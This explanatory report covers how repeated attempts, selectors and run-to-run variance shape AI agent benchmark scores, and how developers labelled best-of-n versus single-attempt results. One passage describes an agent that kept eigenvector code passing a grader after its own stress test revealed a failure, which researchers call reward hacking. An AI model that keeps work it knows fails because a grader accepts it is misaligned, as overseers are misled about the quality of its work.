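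Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a selector that runs checks on each attempt. It derives a list of requirements from the task description without seeing the attempt, so an agent cannot make its job look easier than it was. Other model runs then devise a check for each requirement, carry it out in a copy of the files the agent left, and review the result. Ordinary code combines the outcomes into a verdict ranging from "verified" to "refuted", and the selector ranks attempts by verdict.

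The selector was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, using five recorded attempts per task. All five attempts passed in 50 tasks and all five failed in three, so the selector's choice could affect the result only in the other 36.

| Selector | Correct, all 89 tasks | Correct, 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues' method, using written scores | 74 | 24 |
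| Kwok and colleagues' method, strongest published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Sun and colleagues' checks | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice (pass@5) | 86 | 36 |

The scores from Kwok and colleagues' method were close together. On the mixed tasks, 139 of 180 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so a difference of a few hundredths often decided which attempt ranked first.

The new selector's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct. A selector with few possible verdicts will produce many more ties than one with fine-grained scores, and a real system has to break each tie and submit one attempt, which may be the wrong one. The reported score of 80 is therefore an upper limit on what this selector would have scored in use.

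The selector checked attempts carefully but still failed on six tasks. In two, it approved a wrong attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. One of these checks, for example, needed an image-recognition model that the test environment could not run.

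The selector can also be stricter than the grader. In one task, the agent must write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. The grader passed an attempt that gives a wrong eigenvector for some 2×2 matrices with numbers around 10^23, where rounding wipes out a small but necessary difference. The selector found such a matrix and rejected the attempt. Sun and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking, meaning that it exploits a gap in the grader. That label seems strong for a rounding error at such extreme values, although the agent kept the code after its own stress test revealed a failure. Either way, correctly rejecting such an attempt does not improve the selector's best-of-n score.

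### Why an imperfect selector sets a ceiling

Some systems do not rank a fixed set of attempts. They keep trying until the selector accepts one. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the selector accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A new attempt is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The process stops at the first acceptance, so the chance that the accepted attempt is correct is

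pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so making more attempts does not make an accepted one more likely to be correct. Suppose a selector accepts 95% of correct attempts (t = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). If 20% of the agent's attempts are correct (p = 0.2), an accepted attempt is correct 70% of the time. If only 2% are correct, that falls to 16%.

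In terms of odds, the selector's acceptance of an attempt multiplies the odds that it is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 here. That is enough on an easy task. At p = 2%, however, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the selector would have to accept fewer than one in 460 wrong attempts to be right 90% of the time.

Limiting the number of attempts changes how often the system submits an answer, but not how likely a submitted answer is to be correct. The table shows the task with p = 2% when the system submits nothing unless the selector accepts an attempt.

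| Attempts allowed | Pass@n | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 11.6% | 59.6% | 28.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0% |

Pass@n climbs to 100%, while conversion falls from 95% to 16%. The two factors in the identity are not independent, so a conversion rate measured with ten attempts cannot be applied to a hundred. Users also get more wrong answers, because the system usually reports that it has no answer after one attempt but always submits one after a hundred, and that answer is wrong five times out of six.

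Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short Python functions. They let models write programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests, then graded the accepted program with a much larger set of tests. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch this error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

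Weaker models had more of these false positives. For several of them, the share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt. Such a model could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts if the same tests were used to select its answer. This contradicts the hope, which *Large Language Monkeys* had encouraged, that a cheap model with enough attempts can replace an expensive one.

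Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that was accepted (a false positive). With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even assuming that attempts cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. This is because easy problems get an accepted program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where each attempt is less likely to be correct and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

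Under the formula, more attempts never make a correct submission less likely. They can when a selector picks the attempt with the highest score, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong attempt that the scoring model overrates. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct and every correct attempt scores 0.8. Wrong attempts score lower, except for the 1% of them that contain a particular kind of mistake, which score 0.9. The system is correct 20% of the time with one attempt, 65% with five and 84% with twenty. With a hundred, at least one attempt usually contains the misleading mistake, and the system is correct only 45% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues of how optimising against an imperfect scoring model can make true performance worse.

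It is unclear how often this happens to coding agents. Ma and colleagues compared selectors on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with one, two, four and eight attempts. The score dropped at eight attempts when the system chose at random among the patches that passed its tests, but not when a trained scoring model chose among them. They suggest that false positives, wrong patches that passed the tests, caused the drop. But as long as the tests accept correct patches more often than wrong ones, more independent attempts should not make random choice among the accepted patches worse. With only 100 issues, the drop could also be due to chance.

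One way to raise the ceiling is to use a checker that accepts only correct answers, such as a proof checker in mathematics, which makes f zero. Stroebl and colleagues accept this exception but note that most kinds of work have no such checker. Another way is to use more than one selector, as *Multi-Agent Verification* proposes. If a second selector is as accurate as the one in the example, its errors are independent, and both must approve an answer, accuracy at p = 2% rises from 16% to 65%. If both selectors make the same errors, accuracy stays at 16%. Two runs of one model probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be somewhere in between.

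The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues cover only short functions and tests written by people, and the researchers list agents as future work. Unlike a fixed set of tests, an agent's selector can, for example, look for a new counterexample, as Sun and colleagues' selector did. But for an ordinary bug report, nobody has written tests for the fix in advance, and Stroebl and colleagues expect that tests written by a model could make the problem worse.

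### What each extra point costs

Making n attempts costs roughly n times as much as making one, and selecting among them adds to that cost. The gains vary widely, even on a single benchmark, as shown in the table, where all the figures are for SWE-bench Verified. The table adds a result from *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), in which open-source scoring models chose among 32 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent.

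| System | Attempts per issue | Gain from selection (points) | Gain per extra attempt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| OpenHands with critic | 5 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| *SWE-World* with its own selector | 8 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| CodeMonkeys (compared with random choice) | 10 | 11.6 | 1.3 |
| *SWE-HERO*, 32B model | 32 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The agents and selectors differ between rows, so the rows do not form a single curve. But they show that 32 attempts with one selector can raise the success rate less than five attempts with another.

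Within a single system, each extra attempt usually adds less than the one before. Wang found that the OpenHands score rose by about 2.5 points with each doubling of the number of attempts. The first 2.5 points took one extra attempt. If that trend continued, the same gain would take eight extra attempts when going from eight to sixteen. Yang and colleagues' programming results levelled off even sooner. Their five models solved 419 of 500 cases with one attempt, 450 when the printed examples were used to choose between two programs, and 453 with three programs to choose from.

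CodeMonkeys gives the most detailed cost breakdown. Running it on all 500 issues cost $2,291.90, or about $4.60 per issue. Of this, 60% went to writing the edits, 19% to writing the tests, 15% to finding the relevant files and 6% to selection. The system searches for files only once per issue, however many attempts it makes, so ten attempts cost less than ten times as much as one. If each attempt cost the same, a version with one attempt per issue and no selection would have cost about $535.

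That version would have solved about 229 issues, for $2.30 each. The other nine attempts and the selection cost about $1,757 and solved 58 more issues, for $30 each. Selection accounts for only $132 of this and is by far the cheapest part of the system to spend more on. For another 62 issues, at least one attempt produced a correct edit, but the system did not select it.

Better selection takes longer, though. Sun and colleagues also ran their checks while an agent was still working, so it could correct mistakes before finishing. This raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87 without any parallel attempts, but each run took about ten times as long.

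A system can also group its agents into teams and choose among the teams' results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that best-of-n over independent agents soon stops improving as n grows, even when a verifier can score every attempt. Running ten teams of ten agents and keeping the best team's result beat running 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

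A better model is often the alternative to repeated attempts. In Yang and colleagues' maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% with one attempt at an average cost of 5.1 cents. Three attempts and a judging stage raised that to 86.7% for 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.0% with one attempt for 10.3 cents. DeepSeek charges about half as much at off-peak times, which would make its three attempts slightly cheaper than one by Opus, but still less accurate. On the programming problems, GLM-5 solved 66% with one attempt for 10 cents and 81% with two attempts for 21 cents. DeepSeek's model solved 99% of the same problems on the first attempt for 1.3 cents.

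## How have developers used multiple attempts in their headline scores?

A developer's headline score is the figure it puts in the first lines, main chart or comparison table of an announcement. Some developers have based this score on one attempt per task, others have used a vote or a selection among many attempts, and several have reported both kinds side by side.

### Two scores for one Claude model

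Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) gives two SWE-bench Verified scores each for Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Opus solved 72.5% of the issues with one attempt at each and 79.4% in a "high compute" setting, while Sonnet solved 72.7% and 80.2%. In the high-compute setting, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This selection didn't use the hidden tests, so the higher figures are best-of-n scores, not pass@n.

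Anthropic quoted the single-attempt scores in the main text and explained the higher ones in an appendix. A single run over 500 issues can only produce a multiple of 0.2%, so 72.5% and 72.7% are presumably averages over several runs, although Anthropic didn't say it averaged them.

Anthropic also didn't report the number of parallel attempts or their cost, and a buyer needs both. Sonnet cost a fifth as much per token as Opus. If both models used about the same number of tokens per attempt and the scoring model cost little, Sonnet with selection from five or fewer attempts would have cost no more than a single Opus attempt, and it solved 7.7 percentage points more of the issues. With fifty attempts, Sonnet would have cost ten times as much as a single Opus attempt. The size of the gain doesn't reveal how many attempts Anthropic made, since OpenHands gained more from five attempts than *SWE-HERO*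 did from 32.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic described the single-attempt score in more detail. The score was 77.2%, averaged over ten runs of all 500 issues, with an added instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests first. The model scored 78.2% with a larger context window, but Anthropic reported the lower figure because that configuration had been involved in recent technical faults. Selecting among parallel attempts raised the score to 82.0%. Anthropic again did not report how many attempts it made or what they cost.

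Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by 4.5 points in single-attempt scores and by 1.8 points in selected scores. A reader who compares Sonnet 4's single-attempt 72.7%, from May, with Sonnet 4.5's selected 82%, from September, will see a gain of 9.3 points, more than half of which comes from selection. That mistake is easy to make, since the news report *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK* gave 82 percent as the score with which the model raised the state of the art.

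Kellogg (2025) copied out the SWE-bench Verified scores from the launch comparison:

| Model | Main score | With parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | not given |
| GPT-5 Codex | 74.5% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | not given |

Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 have nearly the same main score, but Sonnet 4's parallel score is 7.4 points higher than GPT-5's only score. Among Anthropic's own models, Opus 4.1 is ahead of Sonnet 4 in the first column but slightly behind it in the second.

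Anthropic had used a selected score more prominently for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The first figure on its product page for programmers, *The best AI for developers*, was 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* attributes that figure to parallel attempts and ranking, and gives 63.7% without them, on a subset of 489 issues. Towards AI gives the model's ordinary score as 62.3%. The two lower scores are compatible because 63.7% of 489 issues is about 62.3% of the full 500. The 62.3% score apparently counts the 11 missing issues as failures. Selection therefore added 6.6 points on the same set of issues, rather than the 8 points between 70.3% and 62.3%.

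Buyers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not get the parallel attempts. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers "have also been experimenting" with them. Parallel attempts could raise scores much more than they did on SWE-bench. According to Towards AI, they raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics exam from 61.3% to 80.0%.

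### Votes and thousand-sample scores at OpenAI

OpenAI had published scores of this kind for its reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), and had disclosed more about how it made them. On the AIME, a 15-question qualifier for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

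In the first sentence of the announcement, OpenAI places o1 among the top 500 students in the country on this exam. Further down, it ties that rank to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached with 1,000 samples per question and a selector. It gives no national rank for the single-sample average of 11.1. OpenAI does not mention the repeated sampling or the selector in the first sentence, which is the part most people will have read.

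The charts separated the two scores more clearly, with a solid bar for each model's single-attempt accuracy and a shaded extension for the result of the 64-sample vote. A table listed both scores for o1, its preview version and the older GPT-4o. In that table, voting raised the preview version from 44.6% to 56.7% on the AIME, but raised o1 only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting also selects a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one, so its gains and losses can nearly cancel.

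OpenAI also entered a model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Human contestants have the same limit, so multiple submissions are part of the task. The system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 of them using the public tests, tests it had written and a scoring function. It earned 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have earned 156. In another run, for which OpenAI openly said it had relaxed the rules, the model made 10,000 submissions per problem with no selector. It earned 362 points and passed the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's grader picked out the good programs in that run, so the score is close to pass@k.

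In December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of its next model, o3, with results that an outside organisation had measured. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of novel puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores on 100 private tasks, at sample sizes that OpenAI had asked for:

| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Total cost | Time per task |
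|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 | 13.8 minutes |

These costs are based on the prices ARC Prize used in December 2025. The additional samples raised the score by 11.8 points for about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per point. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per task. These comparisons are possible only because ARC Prize published the costs, but it didn't give a score for a single sample or describe how the system turned 6 or 1,024 samples into an answer.

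The o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored far lower on the same benchmark, with 41% at the low compute setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. Fewer samples cannot explain the whole difference. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that ARC Prize found the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every compute setting on sale was smaller than the version it had tested for the December scores.

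### The dispute over Grok 3

The best-known argument about multi-attempt scores concerned Grok 3, which xAI announced in February 2025. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the reasoning version scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. xAI labelled the score "cons@64" (consensus at 64), meaning a majority vote among 64 answers.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) puts the single-attempt scores next to the voted ones:

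| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared its own models' voted scores with o3-mini's single-attempt score of 86.6%. With one attempt each, o3-mini ranks first and Grok 3 last, behind xAI's other model. If xAI's two models are scored by a vote over 64 attempts and o3-mini still gets one, the order of all three reverses, with Grok 3 first and o3-mini last.

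In xAI's favour, its text named the method and the number of samples, and OpenAI had included 64-sample votes in its charts for o1 five months earlier. But OpenAI was comparing its own models, and it gave scores with and without voting for each. xAI's chart was meant to show that it had overtaken a competitor, so the score missing from the table, o3-mini's with voting, is the important one. It can't be reliably estimated from xAI's results, because voting added 16 points for Grok 3 and 9 for Grok 3 mini. o3-mini might have gained enough to stay ahead.

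News reports also compared scores obtained by different methods. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* compared three models on GPQA Diamond: Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 84.8 percent with parallel thinking, Grok 3 at 84.6 percent with 64 votes, and o3-mini at 79.7 percent with high effort. Unlike many reports, it gave the method for each score, but the figures don't show whether Claude and Grok scored higher because they were better at science questions or because they had more attempts.

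### Single attempts at Google, and practice in 2026

In its March 2025 announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on maths and science benchmarks without techniques that raise costs, such as majority voting. In the model card for a later preview, Google states that all Gemini 2.5 Pro scores are pass@1, with no voting or parallel computing unless otherwise indicated.

The exception covered coding. In the notes to one comparison table, Google DeepMind explains that its "multiple attempts" scores on SWE-bench come from several runs that the model then re-scores using its own judgment. An unlabeled Gemini figure on SWE-bench, such as the 67.2% in the comparison that Kellogg copied, could therefore come from a single attempt or from multiple attempts. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, the higher one comes from 64 votes for Grok models and from internal scoring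 with parallel computing for others, according to the same notes. Giving both numbers is a better way to handle a rival's scores than silently choosing one.

By 2026, Google had put its practice in writing. Its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that scores are pass@1 except where noted, that a "single attempt" excludes majority voting and parallel computing, and that Google averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. Anthropic had already averaged scores for Sonnet 4.5, using four runs on a computer-use benchmark and five on a set of multilingual questions. A "single-attempt score" can therefore be an average over several runs of the benchmark.

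Google takes most scores for other companies' models from the companies themselves, so its own rule does not apply to every column of its tables. xAI went further in August 2026, when it launched Grok 4.6 with a table comparing four models on ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) quotes the table's footnote, which describes third-party scores as "the best of self-reported or publicly available results." Competitors had seven of the ten winning scores. The rule is generous to competitors and a clear improvement on the Grok 3 chart, but the best published result may come from an unusual setting or a lucky run, and the footnote does not limit the number of attempts behind it.

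OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that scores increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw during training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. That objection applies to single-attempt scores as well as scores selected from multiple attempts, because a model that has memorised a fix will produce it on the first try.

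### When one request starts several attempts

These labels depend on a shared definition of one attempt. Even a plain agent does a lot of work within a single attempt. Anthropic reported that an earlier Claude model sometimes took more than 100 turns on one SWE-bench issue and could try several different solutions before submitting. For a customer-service benchmark, Anthropic raised Claude 4's limit per attempt from 30 steps to 100, though most runs stayed under 30 and only one went past 50.

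Some products now do the same kind of work in parallel. One is Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini for hard problems. A version of it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of six problems. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, then highlighted a passage in which Google said the system could "simultaneously explore and combine multiple possible solutions" before giving one final answer. Users of such a mode send one question and get one answer, and they can't see the other lines of work or choose among them.

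Whether a score counts as one attempt or several depends on what it is supposed to describe. CodeMonkeys made ten attempts at each SWE-bench issue, submitted one, and solved 57.4% of the issues. That is a best-of-10 score for the Claude model inside it, but a pass@1 score for CodeMonkeys as a whole, since the full system ran once on each issue and submitted once.

A product that runs parallel attempts internally still has its own success probability on each task. An evaluator could measure its pass@5, which would take fifty attempts per task if each run of the product made ten.

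Google's pass@1 scores may not be comparable across its models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's definition of a "single attempt" excludes parallel computing. The corresponding paragraph in Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think labels the scores pass@1 but has no such exclusion. If this version of Deep Think works as the olympiad one did, pass@1 accurately describes one attempt by the product, but unlike a Flash attempt, it involves several lines of work and has a different price.

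xAI sold its parallel system as a separate product. Grok 4 Heavy, which came out with Grok 4 in July 2025, sets several agents to work on one question. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports how both did on that exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools, and Heavy scored 44.4%. Two rivals stood at 26.9% and 24.9%. Most of the distance between 25.4% and 44.4% thus came from the tools, and the parallel agents added the last 5.8 points. Heavy was available only on a plan that cost $300 a month, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won’t reveal its system prompt*, notes.

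Developers sometimes sell a different version of a model from the one that earned the headline score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that the Deep Think in the Gemini app was a "variation" of the olympiad model. It tested the public version by hand through the app because Google offered no other way to reach it. For anyone deciding whether to subscribe, the public version is the right one to test.

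### When is a selected score a fair one?

A best-of-n score can be a legitimate single-attempt result for the system as a whole. Nobody penalizes a model for thinking longer before it answers, and making several shorter attempts is another way to use the same computing power. Anthropic's high-compute procedure never used the hidden tests and always ended in one patch. A customer who submits a bug and receives a patch has no reason to care how many drafts the system discarded, as long as the price and waiting time are acceptable.

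The argument holds only if the customer can buy that system at a known price. Grok 4 Heavy roughly meets this condition, though its subscription price gives little indication of what one answer costs. Claude 4's high-compute scores do not meet it, because Anthropic's announcement gave no price for the setting and the scoring model was internal. A buyer could try to rebuild the procedure, since many projects include regression tests and open-source critics exist. But the choice of selector can change the score by more than the whole gain Anthropic reported, as it did in the *SWE-World* experiments. A buyer of the plain model should expect the single-attempt score.

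The table shows what the developers, or ARC Prize for o3, disclosed about each multi-attempt score. It also includes the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, according to its developer's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*.

| System and benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | Number of attempts | Selector | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
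| o1, AIME 2024 | 74% | 83% | 64 | Majority vote | Not given |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 74% | 93% | 1,000 | Learned scoring function | Not given |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | Not given | 75.7% | 6 | Not given | $26 per task |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | Not given | 87.5% | 1,024 | Not given | $4,560 per task |
| Grok 3, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 64 | Majority vote | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 79.4% | Not given | Regression tests, then internal scoring model | Not given |
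| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% | Not given | Regression tests, then internal scoring model | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% | Not given | Regression tests, then internal scoring model | Not given |
| Verdent, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 81.2% | 3 | None (pass@3) | Not given |

Verdent's 81.2% and Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% measure different things. Sonnet's system had to submit one patch per issue, and 82.0% of those patches were correct. Verdent's figure is a pass@3 score, which counts an issue as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and the company stresses that it used no selection. Its customers would get 81.2% only with a perfect selector, and about 76% by picking an attempt at random.

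Selected scores do the most harm when a developer compares its model with rivals. A developer can run its own model many times, but it usually takes competitors' scores from their announcements, where it may find only single-attempt results. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the gain from voting or selection in the cases above ranged from less than one point (o1 on GPQA Diamond) to nearly 19 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2024 mathematics exam). Only scores of the same kind can be compared safely, and for most pairs of models that means single-attempt scores.

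A developer can also benefit from running a benchmark more than once without making parallel attempts. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported the higher of the scores with and without extended thinking on each benchmark, and noted which setting produced it. Customers can switch extended thinking on or off, so this is a much smaller problem than a selector they can't use. But they have to choose the setting before they know which will do better on their work, while Anthropic chose after seeing the results.

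### What independent testers and leaderboards require

One remedy is to allow any number of attempts but limit or report their total cost. ARC Prize's public leaderboard limited the computing cost of an entry to $10,000. The o3 preview with 6 samples stayed within that limit and took first place, while the version with 1,024 samples did not qualify. Because of these results, ARC Prize also required every reported score to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost. Under a cost limit, a cheap model can make many attempts and an expensive one only a few, which suits a buyer with a fixed budget but doesn't show how either model performs with a single attempt.

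Other testers run every model in the same simple setup. Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, notes that developers use different methods for SWE-bench because the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. It gives every model a single tool, a command line, and leaves the rest to the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar approach, with a fairly simple prompt close to the one the benchmark's developers use in their command-line-only tests. These setups don't include a private scoring model, so no developer can gain from having one that its competitors lack.

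Scores from a common setup can be lower than a developer's own, which may be unfair to a model tuned for a particular scaffold, but they are still better for ranking models. A team that has already chosen a product learns more from a test of that product as sold, including its scaffold and any parallel attempts.

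## How much does a single-attempt score vary from run to run?

A shared setup removes one reason why scores differ, but an agent's score still varies between runs of the same benchmark. A run is one pass through all the tasks, with one attempt at each.

### A probability and an estimate of it

Pass@1 is a probability, so nobody can observe it directly. Most papers report the fraction of tasks solved in one benchmark run as pass@1, but that fraction is an estimate. It is correct on average, though the estimate from any single run can be too high or too low.

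Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its pass@1 is 50%, but about a third of its runs will score below 47.8% or above 52.2%. If it instead always solves the same 250 tasks and never solves the others, every run scores exactly 50%.

The variance of a run's score is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the tasks, divided by the square of the number of tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving each task. A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variance, and a task with p = 50% adds the most. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most Bank-World tasks either every time or never, so its score varies less from run to run than Grok 4.7's.

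### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified with three open models. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on software work, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They wrote nano-agent themselves, so no model could have been trained with it. DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym.

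They tested each combination at the temperature its developer recommends and at temperature 0, with ten runs per setting. Each run covered 500 tasks, so the twelve settings required 60,000 attempts, which used 25.6 billion tokens. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
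| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change could therefore report a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

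Results on individual tasks vary far more than the total score. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% on all five (pass^5), so 37.4% of tasks, or about 187 of 500, had mixed results. The total moves by only a few points from run to run because lucky successes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent is more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but it still has mixed results on 27% of tasks.

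### Why temperature 0 does not fix the score

In the experiment, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperatures, although a language model at temperature 0 always writes the most probable next token and should therefore produce identical text for identical requests. Bjarnason and colleagues remark that the variation sometimes increased at temperature 0. Ten runs are too few to establish that, since the true standard deviation can easily be 30% below the measured one or 80% above it.

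The main cause, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), is the changing load on the servers that run the models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the chip divides up and orders its additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model writes.

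Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

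As the Django example showed, one small difference in wording can decide whether an agent's attempt succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task almost always diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding medians were tokens 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delays the first difference, but this matters little because agents' attempts are so long.

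Lowering the temperature can also change the ability that evaluators are trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. Even if an agent produced identical results on every run, its score would still depend partly on luck, because a small change to the model or the prompt would produce a new set of attempts.

### Variation in newer agents

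The agents in this experiment were weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. An agent's score can vary less when it solves nearly every task. At a pass@1 of 95% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed one point. But developers now test their best agents on harder benchmarks, many of which have fewer tasks. The inconsistency that produces a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would produce a standard deviation of 3.6 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and 6.7 points on 25 tasks.

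*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents have to make existing programs run faster, reports three runs for each of eight agents. The standard deviation of an agent's score across its runs ranges from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, and ranked first each time. The agents in second and last place also kept their ranks, but those in third and fourth swapped, as did some of those in fifth to seventh.

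*EvoWeb* (2026) has coding agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications and grades them on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The grades of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.001, which is too little to show which is better. *EvoWeb* acknowledges that three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

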